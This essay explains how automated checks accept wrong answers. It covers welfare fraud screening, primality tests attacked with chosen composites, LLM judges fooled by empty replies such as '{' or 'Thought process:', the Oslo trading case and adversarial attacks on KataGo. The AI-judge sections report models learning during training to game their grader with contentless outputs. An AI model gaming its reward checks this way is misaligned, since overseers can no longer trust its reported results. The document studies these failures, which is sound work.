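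The final categories are uncertain as well. HMRC ends the payments of people who do not respond, and Marks told MPs in January that it deemed the claimants in the roughly 5,600 open cases to have left the country because they had not answered letters or calls. The evidence against much of the ineligible group is therefore probably that they did not reply. This is reasonable evidence here, because a family living in the UK would probably notice the missing money and complain, but it is not proof. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that claimants in the pilot overturned about 14% of the findings of ineligibility on appeal. Conversely, some people who confirmed their eligibility by telephone may not have been entitled to the benefit.

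### The government's case

HMRC estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million a year in Child Benefit, or 2% of spending, and unreported moves abroad are a leading cause. Instead of matching data, HMRC could regularly ask every family to confirm its eligibility. It argues that using travel data spares most families this trouble because it then needs to contact fewer than 2% of them. It also tried relying only on cases where people had told another part of HMRC that they were leaving, but this missed everyone who left without telling anyone.

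HMRC projected from the pilot that it would find about 75,000 ineligible claims and make gross savings of £366 million over five years. It expected the programme and some smaller checks together to save £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually asks for. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year.

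These figures estimate payments prevented, not cash recovered. The £60 million is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, while the average family receives about £1,930 a year. The estimate therefore appears to count several years of payments per claim, and it depends on how long each family would have kept claiming if HMRC had not intervened. It also leaves out the cost of correcting the mistakes, which HMRC had not yet calculated when the auditors reported. Marks now expects total savings to fall short of the government's original estimate of about £350 million.

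HMRC also defended stopping payments before asking questions. In an internal report from November 2025, quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, it argued that a suspension protects public money and has the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". The loss of income was therefore partly a way of getting people to produce evidence. HMRC predicted in the same report that about 64% of the claimants would prove ineligible. This was close to the pilot's result, but HMRC had since removed the employment check that helped produce that result.

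### The second rollout

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a different order of steps. Claimants now have a month to respond before HMRC stops any payment, and another month before it makes a final decision. They need travel bookings and bank statements as evidence, and no longer have to ask a school or doctor for a letter. Most people receive a shorter form, and since April they have been able to send documents online.

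Other changes reduce the number of wrong flags:

- Staff check employment records before they contact anyone.
- The travel data includes ferries and trains through the Channel Tunnel.
- HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who left the UK through Ireland.
- It also excludes cases in which the child was born after the absence.

The employment check still cannot help people who are self-employed or live on benefits. The Detail reports that these two groups make up most cases.

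HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 a week from late April, with a separate team checking every case. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout, and presents this as evidence that the scheme still finds many ineligible claims. The comparison is premature because five out of six cases were still open, and in the first rollout the share of ineligible claimants among closed cases changed fivefold in two months.

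HMRC plans to look further back for absences to make up for some of the lost savings. It promises to exclude absences that ended before the family claimed and not to investigate anyone twice over the same trip. Checking a longer period could identify more people who moved abroad years ago, but it also means asking more families for evidence about old journeys.

### Which part was at fault

The three schemes went wrong in different places, and repairing one part would not have fixed the others, although critics often describe such cases as failures of an algorithm or of bad data.

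| | Robodebt | MiDAS | UK Child Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | A yearly average stood in for fortnightly income | A mismatch or silence stood in for intent to deceive | A missing return record stood in for emigration |
| Data | Totals were usually right, but employment dates could be wrong | Wage records did not show which week's work the pay was for | Records included unused bookings and missed many return journeys |
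| Law | Averaging alone could not establish a debt | Claimants argued that they had no fair notice or hearing | HMRC had legal power to use the data, but critics dispute whether it met data protection rules |
| Policy choice | Raise a debt unless the person disproves it | Impose a fraud penalty if the person does not reply | Stop payments first and ask for evidence afterwards |

If a fault would remain even with perfect records, it lies in the proxy. Robodebt is the clearest case, because the woman in the example receives a false debt even though her employer reported her pay exactly. Fortnightly payslips would have prevented the error, but more accurate tax data would not. MiDAS had a similar fault, because it is impossible to tell from a discrepancy alone, even a real one, whether someone lied or made a mistake.

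The British scheme used a better proxy than Robodebt did. With complete travel records, a 12-week absence would have been good evidence against a claim, because an absence of more than eight weeks normally ends entitlement, except for groups such as government staff posted abroad. Most of the known false matches came from gaps in the data, so adding ferry and train journeys improves the British scheme, whereas another source of annual totals could not have fixed Robodebt.

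Whether a method is lawful is a separate question from whether it is accurate, because an agency may need a statute that allows it to use the method. In the British case, the Digital Economy Act allowed the departments to share the data, and HMRC says Child Benefit legislation lets it suspend a payment when eligibility is in doubt. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital privacy, argues that HMRC broke data protection rules. The regulator told The Detail that it was considering the information it had received.

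Suspending payments first was a policy choice. An average family receives about £160 a month, so if HMRC had given everyone in the first rollout a month's notice, it would have paid the 9,300 ineligible families about £1.5 million more, some of which it could have recovered later. That is 2.5% of the £60 million it expects to save. Each month of suspension would withhold about £2.3 million from the 14,400 eligible families until HMRC restored their payments. Even with the same travel data and the same errors, a month's notice would have given most of those families the chance to send their evidence before they lost any money.

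## Checks that accept wrong answers

HMRC staff ran an acceptance test when they looked for a UK employer before acting on a travel match. The test was itself a heuristic, since it could not clear a self-employed parent. Many acceptance tests are heuristics, because an exact check would take too long or nobody knows how to write one. They can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Accepting a wrong answer, a false positive, is usually worse, because the system then acts on it.

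Developers usually measure a test's false positive rate on ordinary inputs. The rate can be much higher on inputs that someone has deliberately chosen, just as running times can be much longer. Tests for prime numbers are a good example because mathematicians have calculated limits on the rate for both kinds of input.

### The Miller-Rabin test

Encryption software needs prime numbers that are hundreds of digits long. Exact tests for primes tend to be slow, so most programs use a heuristic that looks for signs that a number is composite (a product of smaller numbers).

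One test for whether a number is prime uses a theorem by Pierre de Fermat. If $n$ is prime and the base $a$ is not a multiple of $n$, then $a^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. Any other remainder proves that $n$ is composite. But some composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass this test for every base that shares no prime factor with them. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17.

The Miller-Rabin test also checks the intermediate steps in computing $a^{n-1}$. The program writes $n-1$ as $2^e d$, where $d$ is odd, computes $a^d$ and squares it repeatedly. If $n$ is prime, squaring can give a remainder of 1 only if the previous remainder was 1 or $n-1$, so the remainders must start with 1 or include $n-1$. For 561 and base 2, $d$ is 35 and the remainders are 263, 166, 67 and 1. Squaring 67 gives a remainder of 1, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 is composite.

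Some composites still pass. For 2047, which is 23 × 89, $n-1$ is 2 × 1023, so with base 2 the program only has to check the remainder when $2^{1023}$ is divided by 2047. $2^{11}$ is 2048, which leaves a remainder of 1, and since 1023 is 11 × 93, $2^{1023}$ is a power of $2^{11}$ and also leaves 1. The test therefore accepts 2047 as prime. With base 3 the remainder is 1565, and the test correctly rejects the number. Of the 2,046 possible bases, 242 give the wrong result.

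For any odd composite, at most a quarter of the bases give the wrong result, so a composite passes a test with $t$ random bases with probability at most $4^{-t}$. With 40 bases, that bound is $2^{-80}$, or less than one in $10^{24}$. Someone who supplies the number cannot prepare for random bases, which serve the same purpose as the secret seed in a hash table.

### Composites built to pass

A program that generates its own primes can use far fewer than 40 bases because it tests random numbers, and most random composites fail with nearly every base. The larger the number, the fewer bases the program needs to keep the error rate below $2^{-80}$. These lower counts do not apply to a number that someone else supplies.

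In *Prime and Prejudice* (2018), Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues tested how widely used encryption and mathematics libraries handle such numbers. They built 2,048-bit composites that OpenSSL, in its default configuration, accepted with probability 1/16, the highest possible for a test with two random bases. OpenSSL's documented error rate was below $2^{-80}$. If an application rejects a bad number without raising an alarm, an attacker can keep sending these composites until one is accepted, which takes 16 attempts on average.

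Fixed bases are worse, because an attacker who knows them can construct a composite that passes every time. Arnault (1995) did this in *Rabin-Miller primality test* for the bases used by the algebra program ScratchPad. According to *U-Bit Collapse in Arnault Composites* (2026), the technique is to choose prime factors $p_i$ for which the numbers $p_i - 1$ have common divisors. In 2047, for example, these numbers are 22 and 88, and 22 divides both. *Ours go to 211* (2026) describes composites that pass a related test, Solovay-Strassen, with 47 prime bases.

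Bases that look random can also be predictable. The GMP library's random number generator always started in the same state, so the bases depended only on the number under test. Four other libraries drew bases at random from a fixed list of primes. A composite that passes the test with every prime on the list will pass no matter how many rounds the user requests.

| Library | How often it accepted the researchers' composites | Developers' response in 2018 |
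|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 1 time in 16 by default | Left the default settings weak against chosen numbers |
| GNU GMP | Always, with up to 15 rounds | No change |
| GNU Mini-GMP | Always, with up to 101 rounds | No change |
| Cryptlib | Always | No change, but they pointed to a comment in the code about the test's limits |
| LibTomMath and LibTomCrypt | Always | Planned to switch to the Baillie-PSW test |
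| WolfSSL | Always | Changed how the library picks bases and added rounds |
| JavaScript Big Number | Always | No reply |
| Botan | Up to the limit of $4^{-t}$ | Added rounds and a second kind of test |
| Bouncy Castle (C#) | Up to the limit of $4^{-t}$ | Replaced the check with a list of approved numbers |

The 15 rounds at which GMP failed were the minimum that its own documentation recommended.

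These errors matter in a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two parties agree on a secret key over a public connection. Both use the same large public numbers, some of which, including the modulus $p$, must be prime. The messaging app Telegram, for example, gets these numbers from its server. If the app accepted a suitable composite in place of a prime, whoever constructed the composite could work out the key by watching the traffic. Albrecht and colleagues constructed sets of numbers that allow this attack and pass the checks in Bouncy Castle and Botan. Their methods did not work on OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman check, which requires both $p$ and $(p-1)/2$ to be prime.

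The developers of socat, a data-transfer tool, had already replaced a 1,024-bit number in its code because it was not prime. They did not know how it had been chosen and could not rule out a deliberate back door.

Part of the problem was that programmers had to choose the number of rounds themselves. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson later proposed a test that takes only the number being tested as input and has a guarantee that holds for all inputs.

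### The Baillie-PSW test

Albrecht and colleagues recommend the Baillie-PSW test, which dates from 1980. It combines base-2 Miller-Rabin with a Lucas test, which checks for a different sign that a number is composite. For 2047, the Lucas test uses the sequence 1, 3, 7, 47, 2207 and so on, in which each number after 3 is 2 less than the square of the one before. If 2047 were prime, it would divide one of the first 11 numbers. It divides none of them, so Baillie-PSW rejects 2047.

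No composite is known to pass both parts. Baillie, Fiori and Wagstaff knew of none after 40 years when they wrote *Strengthening the Baillie-PSW Primality Test* (2020), and *U-Bit Collapse in Arnault Composites* still called constructing one an open problem in January 2026. Epoch AI's *A Baillie–PSW Pseudoprime* poses the problem to AI systems and lists it as unsolved. The change log of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection, which includes such challenges, mentions no solution up to September 2026.

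Researchers have verified that no composite below $2^{64}$ passes the Baillie-PSW test, but encryption uses far larger numbers. The mathematician Carl Pomerance sketched an argument that many composites should pass. Because the test makes no random choices, a composite that passes once will pass every time. A program can guard against this by adding $t$ Miller-Rabin rounds with random bases. Any composite, including one that passes Baillie-PSW, has at most a $4^{-t}$ chance of passing all of these rounds.

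### AI judges and empty answers

A language model that grades answers has no error bound like $4^{-t}$. Developers use these models because checkers with fixed rules often reject correct answers in an unexpected format. On VerifyBench, a public set of graded answers, a rule-based checker was right 67% of the time and GPT-4o 94%.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave AI judges a question, its correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response was correct. They used ten responses with no content:

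- a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon
- "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step."
- "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish

The questions came from five collections, including school arithmetic, competition maths and general reasoning. GPT-4o accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 35.9% of the arithmetic questions (35% in the paper's text), and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to 53.6%. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted the blank space for 66.8% of the questions in MATH, a collection of high-school problems. It accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the problems from the AIME competition.

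The table compares these false positive rates with how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Mean false positive rate | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
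| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.87 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as closely as GPT-4o did, but it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. The agreement test could not reveal this because it used only real attempts at the questions.

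Zhao and colleagues also had judges reason before grading and took a majority vote over five attempts. This lowered the mean false positive rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions worked better on maths, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's mean rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning, the model's rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often can't grade those answers without the question.

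### Training on a judge's grades

Developers also use AI judges in reinforcement learning, where a model answers many questions and training makes the answers with high grades more common. Training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, so it can expose the judge's weaknesses without anyone looking for them. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem this way. In one of their training runs, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was producing phrases such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct.

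A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can be easier to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found this when comparing AI judges with rule-based checkers, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found it with two related judges. One graded 97.9% of answers correctly and the other 93.3%, but the more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. In training on hard problems, models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

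Which pattern a model first learns to exploit depends on how often the model produces it as well as how often the judge wrongly accepts it (the false positive rate). Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the two rates. Suppose 2% of a model's responses are "Thought process:" and the judge accepts 60% of them, while 0.5% are "{" and the judge accepts 90% of those. Out of 256 responses, about 3.1 earn a reward for "Thought process:" and 1.2 for "{", so training should reinforce "Thought process:" first. In the main experiments, the pattern with the highest product came first in all 12 runs that led to exploitation, while the pattern with the highest false positive rate came first in only 6.

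Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem, and if the judge accepts a share $q$ of them, each accepted response gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The weight is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of responses and 0.7 when it accepts 64%. An accepted empty answer therefore has more influence when the model gets few real answers right.

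In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, and each time the model exploited another. Blocking the pattern that had previously come first, as they did in two of the runs, delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps out of 300.

These experiments used a small model, and the researchers had to teach it the patterns first. Without this preparation, only 19 of its 174,760 responses contained any of the patterns, and 300 steps of training led to no exploitation. The results are therefore better evidence about which weakness a model first learns to exploit during training than about how often it learns to exploit one.

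### Retrained judges and newer models

To reduce these errors, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. They added 20,000 examples labelled as wrong. Each was only the opening sentence of a model-written solution, so it gave a plan without solving the problem. They trained the two Master-RM judges in the table on the combined set. The new examples account for only part of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model for both Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B, had a mean false positive rate of 12.6%. Training on the original examples reduced it to 1.1%, and adding the new ones reduced it to 0.1%.

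The repair carried over to the ten test responses, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, but these were still short openers and punctuation marks. Attackers can find other strings by using software to search for phrases with a similar meaning. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, one phrase, "mental process", fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of arithmetic questions.

Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of pattern, including fake system messages and claims that an expert has approved the answer. They did not test the Master-RMs, so it is uncertain how well those judges resist such patterns. In the game of Go, programs retrained to resist known attacks still lost to new attacks.

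Results vary widely among models from 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" as an answer to 84.7% of 471 maths problems, but "Thought process:" to only 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4% and none of the other 12 strings. The instructions for both judges left out the question, but this precaution did not stop Qwen3.6-35B from accepting "{".

### Answers that come with evidence

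Some programs, called certifying algorithms, can avoid the problem by returning evidence with each answer. A separate checker verifies the evidence, and this is usually much simpler than finding the answer.

Suppose a manager wants to divide workers into two shifts so that no two people who have quarrelled work together. The program puts one person on the early shift, everyone who has quarrelled with them on the late shift, and so on. If this succeeds, the two lists of names are the evidence, and the checker confirms that each quarrel involves one person from each list.

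If no such division exists, the evidence is a ring of quarrels among an odd number of people, for example between Ana and Ben, Ben and Carla, and Carla and Ana. People around a ring would have to alternate between shifts, which is impossible with an odd number. The program finds the ring when two people it has put on the same shift have quarrelled. It traces the chains of quarrels that put them there back until they meet. Together the chains have an even number of links, and the quarrel between the two people makes the total odd. The checker only has to confirm that these quarrels are real and count them.

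A bug may cause the program to produce evidence that the checker rejects, but it cannot make a correct checker accept a wrong answer, no matter who chose the input.

Two factors prove that a number is composite, and Epoch AI requires them for any proposed counterexample to Baillie-PSW. Similar evidence exists for prime numbers. To prove that 23 is prime, a program can supply the base 5. Dividing $5^{22}$ by 23 leaves a remainder of 1, while $5^{11}$ leaves 22 and $5^2$ leaves 2. Since 2 and 11 are the only prime factors of 22, no positive power of 5 below the 22nd leaves 1. If 23 were composite, some lower power would leave 1, so 23 must be prime. For a large number $n$, the evidence also has to prove that the factors of $n-1$ are prime. Finding those factors may take a long time, but a server that supplies numbers for a key exchange could do it once and send the proof with the numbers.

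### Proof logs and formal proofs

The conflict-driven solvers described earlier also produce evidence for their answers. If a solution exists, the solver returns it and the checker tests it against every condition. If none exists, the solver returns a log of the new conditions it recorded after each contradiction.

Suppose a problem has four conditions on two variables, x and y, and each condition rules out one of the four combinations of true and false. The solver's log might begin with the new condition "x is true". The checker tests this by assuming that x is false. One of the original conditions then forces y to be true and another forces it to be false, so x cannot be false. With x true, the other two conditions contradict each other in the same way, which proves that there is no solution. A real log can contain millions of such steps and be far larger than the problem. No known form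 of evidence stays short for every unsolvable problem.

In Lean, a small program checks every step of a mathematical proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) requires AI systems to submit Lean proofs for 68 open problems, which have no known answers to compare with. But the check covers only the formal statement someone has written in Lean, which may differ from the original problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

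An automatic checker can also be too strict. Epoch AI removed two problems from its collection in July 2026 because their checkers might have missed correct solutions.

### Decisions that allow no such evidence

For many planning problems, it is easier to check that an answer is valid than that it is the best one. We can easily check that a delivery route visits every address, but no known form of short proof can always show that no shorter route exists. A limit on the best possible result can sometimes show how far an answer could be from the best. For example, if items with a total size of 20 units must go into bins that hold 10 each, any packing needs at least two bins, so a packing that uses three has at most one too many.

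When a decision depends on a fact about the world, a program can check a document that records the fact, but not whether the document is true. In the British Child Benefit scheme, a checker could have confirmed that a claimant's name was on a passenger list, but not that the claimant had boarded the plane.

Other decisions, such as whether an essay deserves a high mark or a customer's complaint is reasonable, have no exact standard for a checker to apply. For predictions, the evidence does not exist yet. A bank cannot prove today that a borrower will repay a loan in five years, and if it refuses the loan, it will never find out whether the borrower would have repaid it.

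## Opponents who learn a system's rule and exploit it

A bank cannot know who will repay, so it has to rely on a score, and applicants who find out what raises the score can raise it without becoming safer borrowers. An opponent can steer a decision in this way only if the system responds predictably, the opponent can observe it or send it test inputs, and the gain is worth the effort. The opponent can also be a machine, as when an automated training process found and exploited AI judges' acceptance of empty answers.

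Suppose an email filter adds points for suspicious words and subtracts one point for each word on a list of words common in ordinary letters, such as "regards" and "meeting". It blocks every message that scores 4 or more. An advert contains one suspicious word worth 3 points and another worth 2, so it scores 5 and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "regards", the advert scores 4 and the filter still blocks it. If the sender also adds "meeting", the advert scores 3 and reaches the inbox, although it sells the same product.

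The sender can discover these words without seeing the filter's code. He opens an account with the same email provider and sends himself a message that scores exactly 4. He then resends it with a different word added each time. If the message arrives, the added word has a negative score. Testing 100 words takes 100 messages, which cost almost nothing. The filter may have been accurate on past mail, but spammers had no reason to write "regards" before it helped them get past the filter.

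### Strategic classification

In 2016, Moritz Hardt and three co-authors gave this problem a mathematical form in a paper called *Strategic Classification*. The system's operator first chooses a rule, and people then respond to it. A person changes a measured feature when the benefit of a better decision exceeds the cost of the change. If $x$ stands for someone's true features, they present the features $x'$ that maximise

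$$b\,f(x') - c(x, x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is 1 if the system accepts them and 0 if it does not, $b$ is the benefit of acceptance, and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of changing $x$ to $x'$.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 60. A loan is worth £155 to each applicant, and raising the score by one point costs £10. Applicants will pay for up to 15 extra points, so everyone with a true score of 45 or more gets a loan. The bank can correct for this by raising the threshold to 75. Someone with a true score of 60 will pay £150 to reach it, but someone with 59 will not, because it would cost £160. Loans again go only to people with true scores of at least 60, but those below 75 now have to pay for points they did not need before.

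The correction works only if the cost is the same for everyone. An applicant who can buy points for £5 each will buy up to 31, and can reach 75 from a true score of 44. One who pays £20 per point will buy at most 7, and needs a true score of at least 68. Hardt and his co-authors showed that a nearly optimal rule is easy to compute when costs have a certain simple form, but that finding one is NP-hard in general.

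Some changes people make to raise their scores also make them better candidates. Paying off a debt may raise the score and make the next loan safer, whereas moving the debt to a relative's name raises only the score.

### Two day traders and a pricing program

In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently learned how the pricing program of a broker, Timber Hill, reacted to small trades. Timber Hill used the program to offer to buy and sell certain shares on the Oslo stock exchange all day, and profited by buying at slightly lower prices than it sold at.

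After each trade with the two men, the program moved both prices by an amount that did not depend on how many shares were traded. Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that this was not hard to notice. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Information Age quotes him as saying.

According to the full judgment, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the traders used this by buying a fairly large number of shares, pushing the price up with a series of small purchases, and then selling everything back to the program. The following example uses invented prices in kroner and assumes each trade moves both prices by 1.

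| Step | Number of shares | Price per share | Program's buying and selling prices afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 99 and 101 |
| Buy one large lot | 1,000 | 101 | 100 and 102 |
| Buy five small lots | 10 each | 102, 103, 104, 105, 106 | 105 and 107 |
| Sell three large lots | 350 each | 105, 104, 103 | 102 and 104 |

The trader pays 106,200 kroner and receives 109,200, for a profit of 3,000 before commission. The five small purchases raise the price as much as five large ones would, and selling in large lots lowers it in fewer steps. If the program had moved its prices by 1 krone per 1,000 shares, the small purchases would have raised the price by only 0.05 kroner, and the trader would have lost money.

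The men also used the method in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. They chose shares that few others traded, in the shipping companies Odfjell and Wilh. Wilhelmsen and the energy company Hafslund. They usually finished within minutes, before anyone else could disturb the pattern. Veiby made 243,000 kroner in 42 episodes and Larsen about 156,000 in 30, before commission, though they sometimes lost money. The exchange's monitoring system raised several alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the Odfjell shares because its price was swinging so much.

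### Why the courts disagreed

Norwegian law prohibits trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secure an artificial price. In October 2010, Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. TradeWinds reports that Veiby received a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen 90 days. They also had to give up 165,000 and 105,000 kroner respectively.

*Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a set of slides from a seminar for investment firms, quotes the court's reasons. The court found that the only purpose of the small trades was to make the program react. It stressed that the charge was for misleading the market, not Timber Hill, and warned that such trading could grow and weaken trust in share prices if allowed.

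An appeal court acquitted the men a year later, partly because it thought an artificial price had to last for some time. The prosecution appealed, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two, as Finextra reported in *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*.

All five judges agreed that the trades met the legal definition of manipulation. Unlike ordinary speculators, who try to predict price movements, these traders caused them. The judges also rejected the appeal court's argument about time, citing an EU ruling on a price that had been artificial for one second.

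The disagreement was about an unwritten exception in Norwegian criminal law for conduct that fits the wording of an offence but that lawmakers did not mean to punish. The majority applied it, though with some doubt, for several reasons:

- Expert witnesses and others in the market regarded the method as acceptable.
- The men had traded openly and given no false information.
- They were small traders, and their purchases were unlikely to mislead others because they left most of the shares on offer unsold.
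- Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way, which made the market more efficient.

The majority also noted that adapting to other traders' habits is normal. A firm may reasonably choose a simple program and accept that others will sometimes profit from it, because a better program could cost more than the losses. The judges were reluctant to use criminal law to limit how investors respond to such a program.

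The two dissenting judges rejected the comparison with an ordinary bad trader. A person who kept losing money would soon stop, but the program continued for months because nobody responsible for it noticed the fault. Each time, the men created a false price in a public market, purely for profit. The judges thought the men should have reported the weakness to the financial regulator. They also noted that the head of derivatives at a large bank had complained to the exchange several times, and that the price swings had affected the bank's products.

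The Supreme Court of Norway says in its English summary that it acquitted the men partly because they reacted to an inefficiency and did not really manipulate the market. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that their trades met the definition of manipulation. The acquittal also rested on the details of the case, including the small scale of the trading, so it did not make every such scheme legal. A month later, in Knudsen (2012), *Robotsaken*, the prosecutor was still asking whether people were now free to manipulate a market when the other party was a robot.

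### Training a program to beat KataGo

Larsen and Veiby found their method by watching, but researchers have since automated this kind of search, most thoroughly in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

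*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo uses a neural network, trained on games against itself, to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning. It also searches possible continuations before each move. The number of visits measures how much it searches, and with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

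The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, which did not learn from these games. The adversary started by playing randomly and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but could not inspect the network's internal values. It first played against an early version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

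The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But a new adversary, trained the same way against the corrected program, found the cyclic attack.

### What the cyclic attack makes KataGo misjudge

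In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a large ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside first, as an amateur would. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

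David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from nearby points. To count a group's liberties, the network may have learned to pass subtotals from stone to stone. This works for a group with ends, but in a ring a subtotal can go all the way round, so the network would count the same liberties two or three times and greatly overestimate the ring's safety.

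Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the small group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, so training did little to favour a better method.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary does not play well in general, and even amateurs can beat it.

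One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Other people have beaten several other strong Go programs in the same way.

### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to protect a Go program. They judged each defence by training new adversaries against it, because a defence that stops a known attack can still fail against a variant.

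The first defence was to train on examples of the attack. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo then stopped losing to the original adversary. But when the researchers retrained that adversary against the defended program, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The retraining took 8% as much computation as the defence, and the new attack was a slight variation on the old one.

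Another adversary got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo would need to take one back but couldn't, because the rules prohibited repeating an earlier position. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits. The developer added examples of both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift attack won no games at 512 visits, and the cyclic variant's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The researchers then trained another adversary, which used a larger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

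For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were against itself. The final version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The version from before the nine rounds won 66% of games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits.

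For the third defence, the researchers replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can exchange information directly with every other part. This should have helped if Wu's explanation were complete. They trained the new program from scratch, and it reached about the level of top human players. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, an adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

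The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore positions that both copies misjudge. They could not rule out that a much larger transformer would avoid the problem.

### How far more search helps

A program that searches further ahead has more chances to detect a mistake. The table shows how often adversaries won when the program they attacked searched more. Each row shows a different adversary, trained against that program or a closely related one.

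| Program under attack | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Adversary's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |

In the last three rows, 16 times as much search lowered the adversary's win rate by 17 to 38 percentage points. In the first row, about 2,400 times as much search lowered it by 25 points, although the 72% comes from only 50 games. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on powerful consumer hardware, so this much search is not a practical defence.

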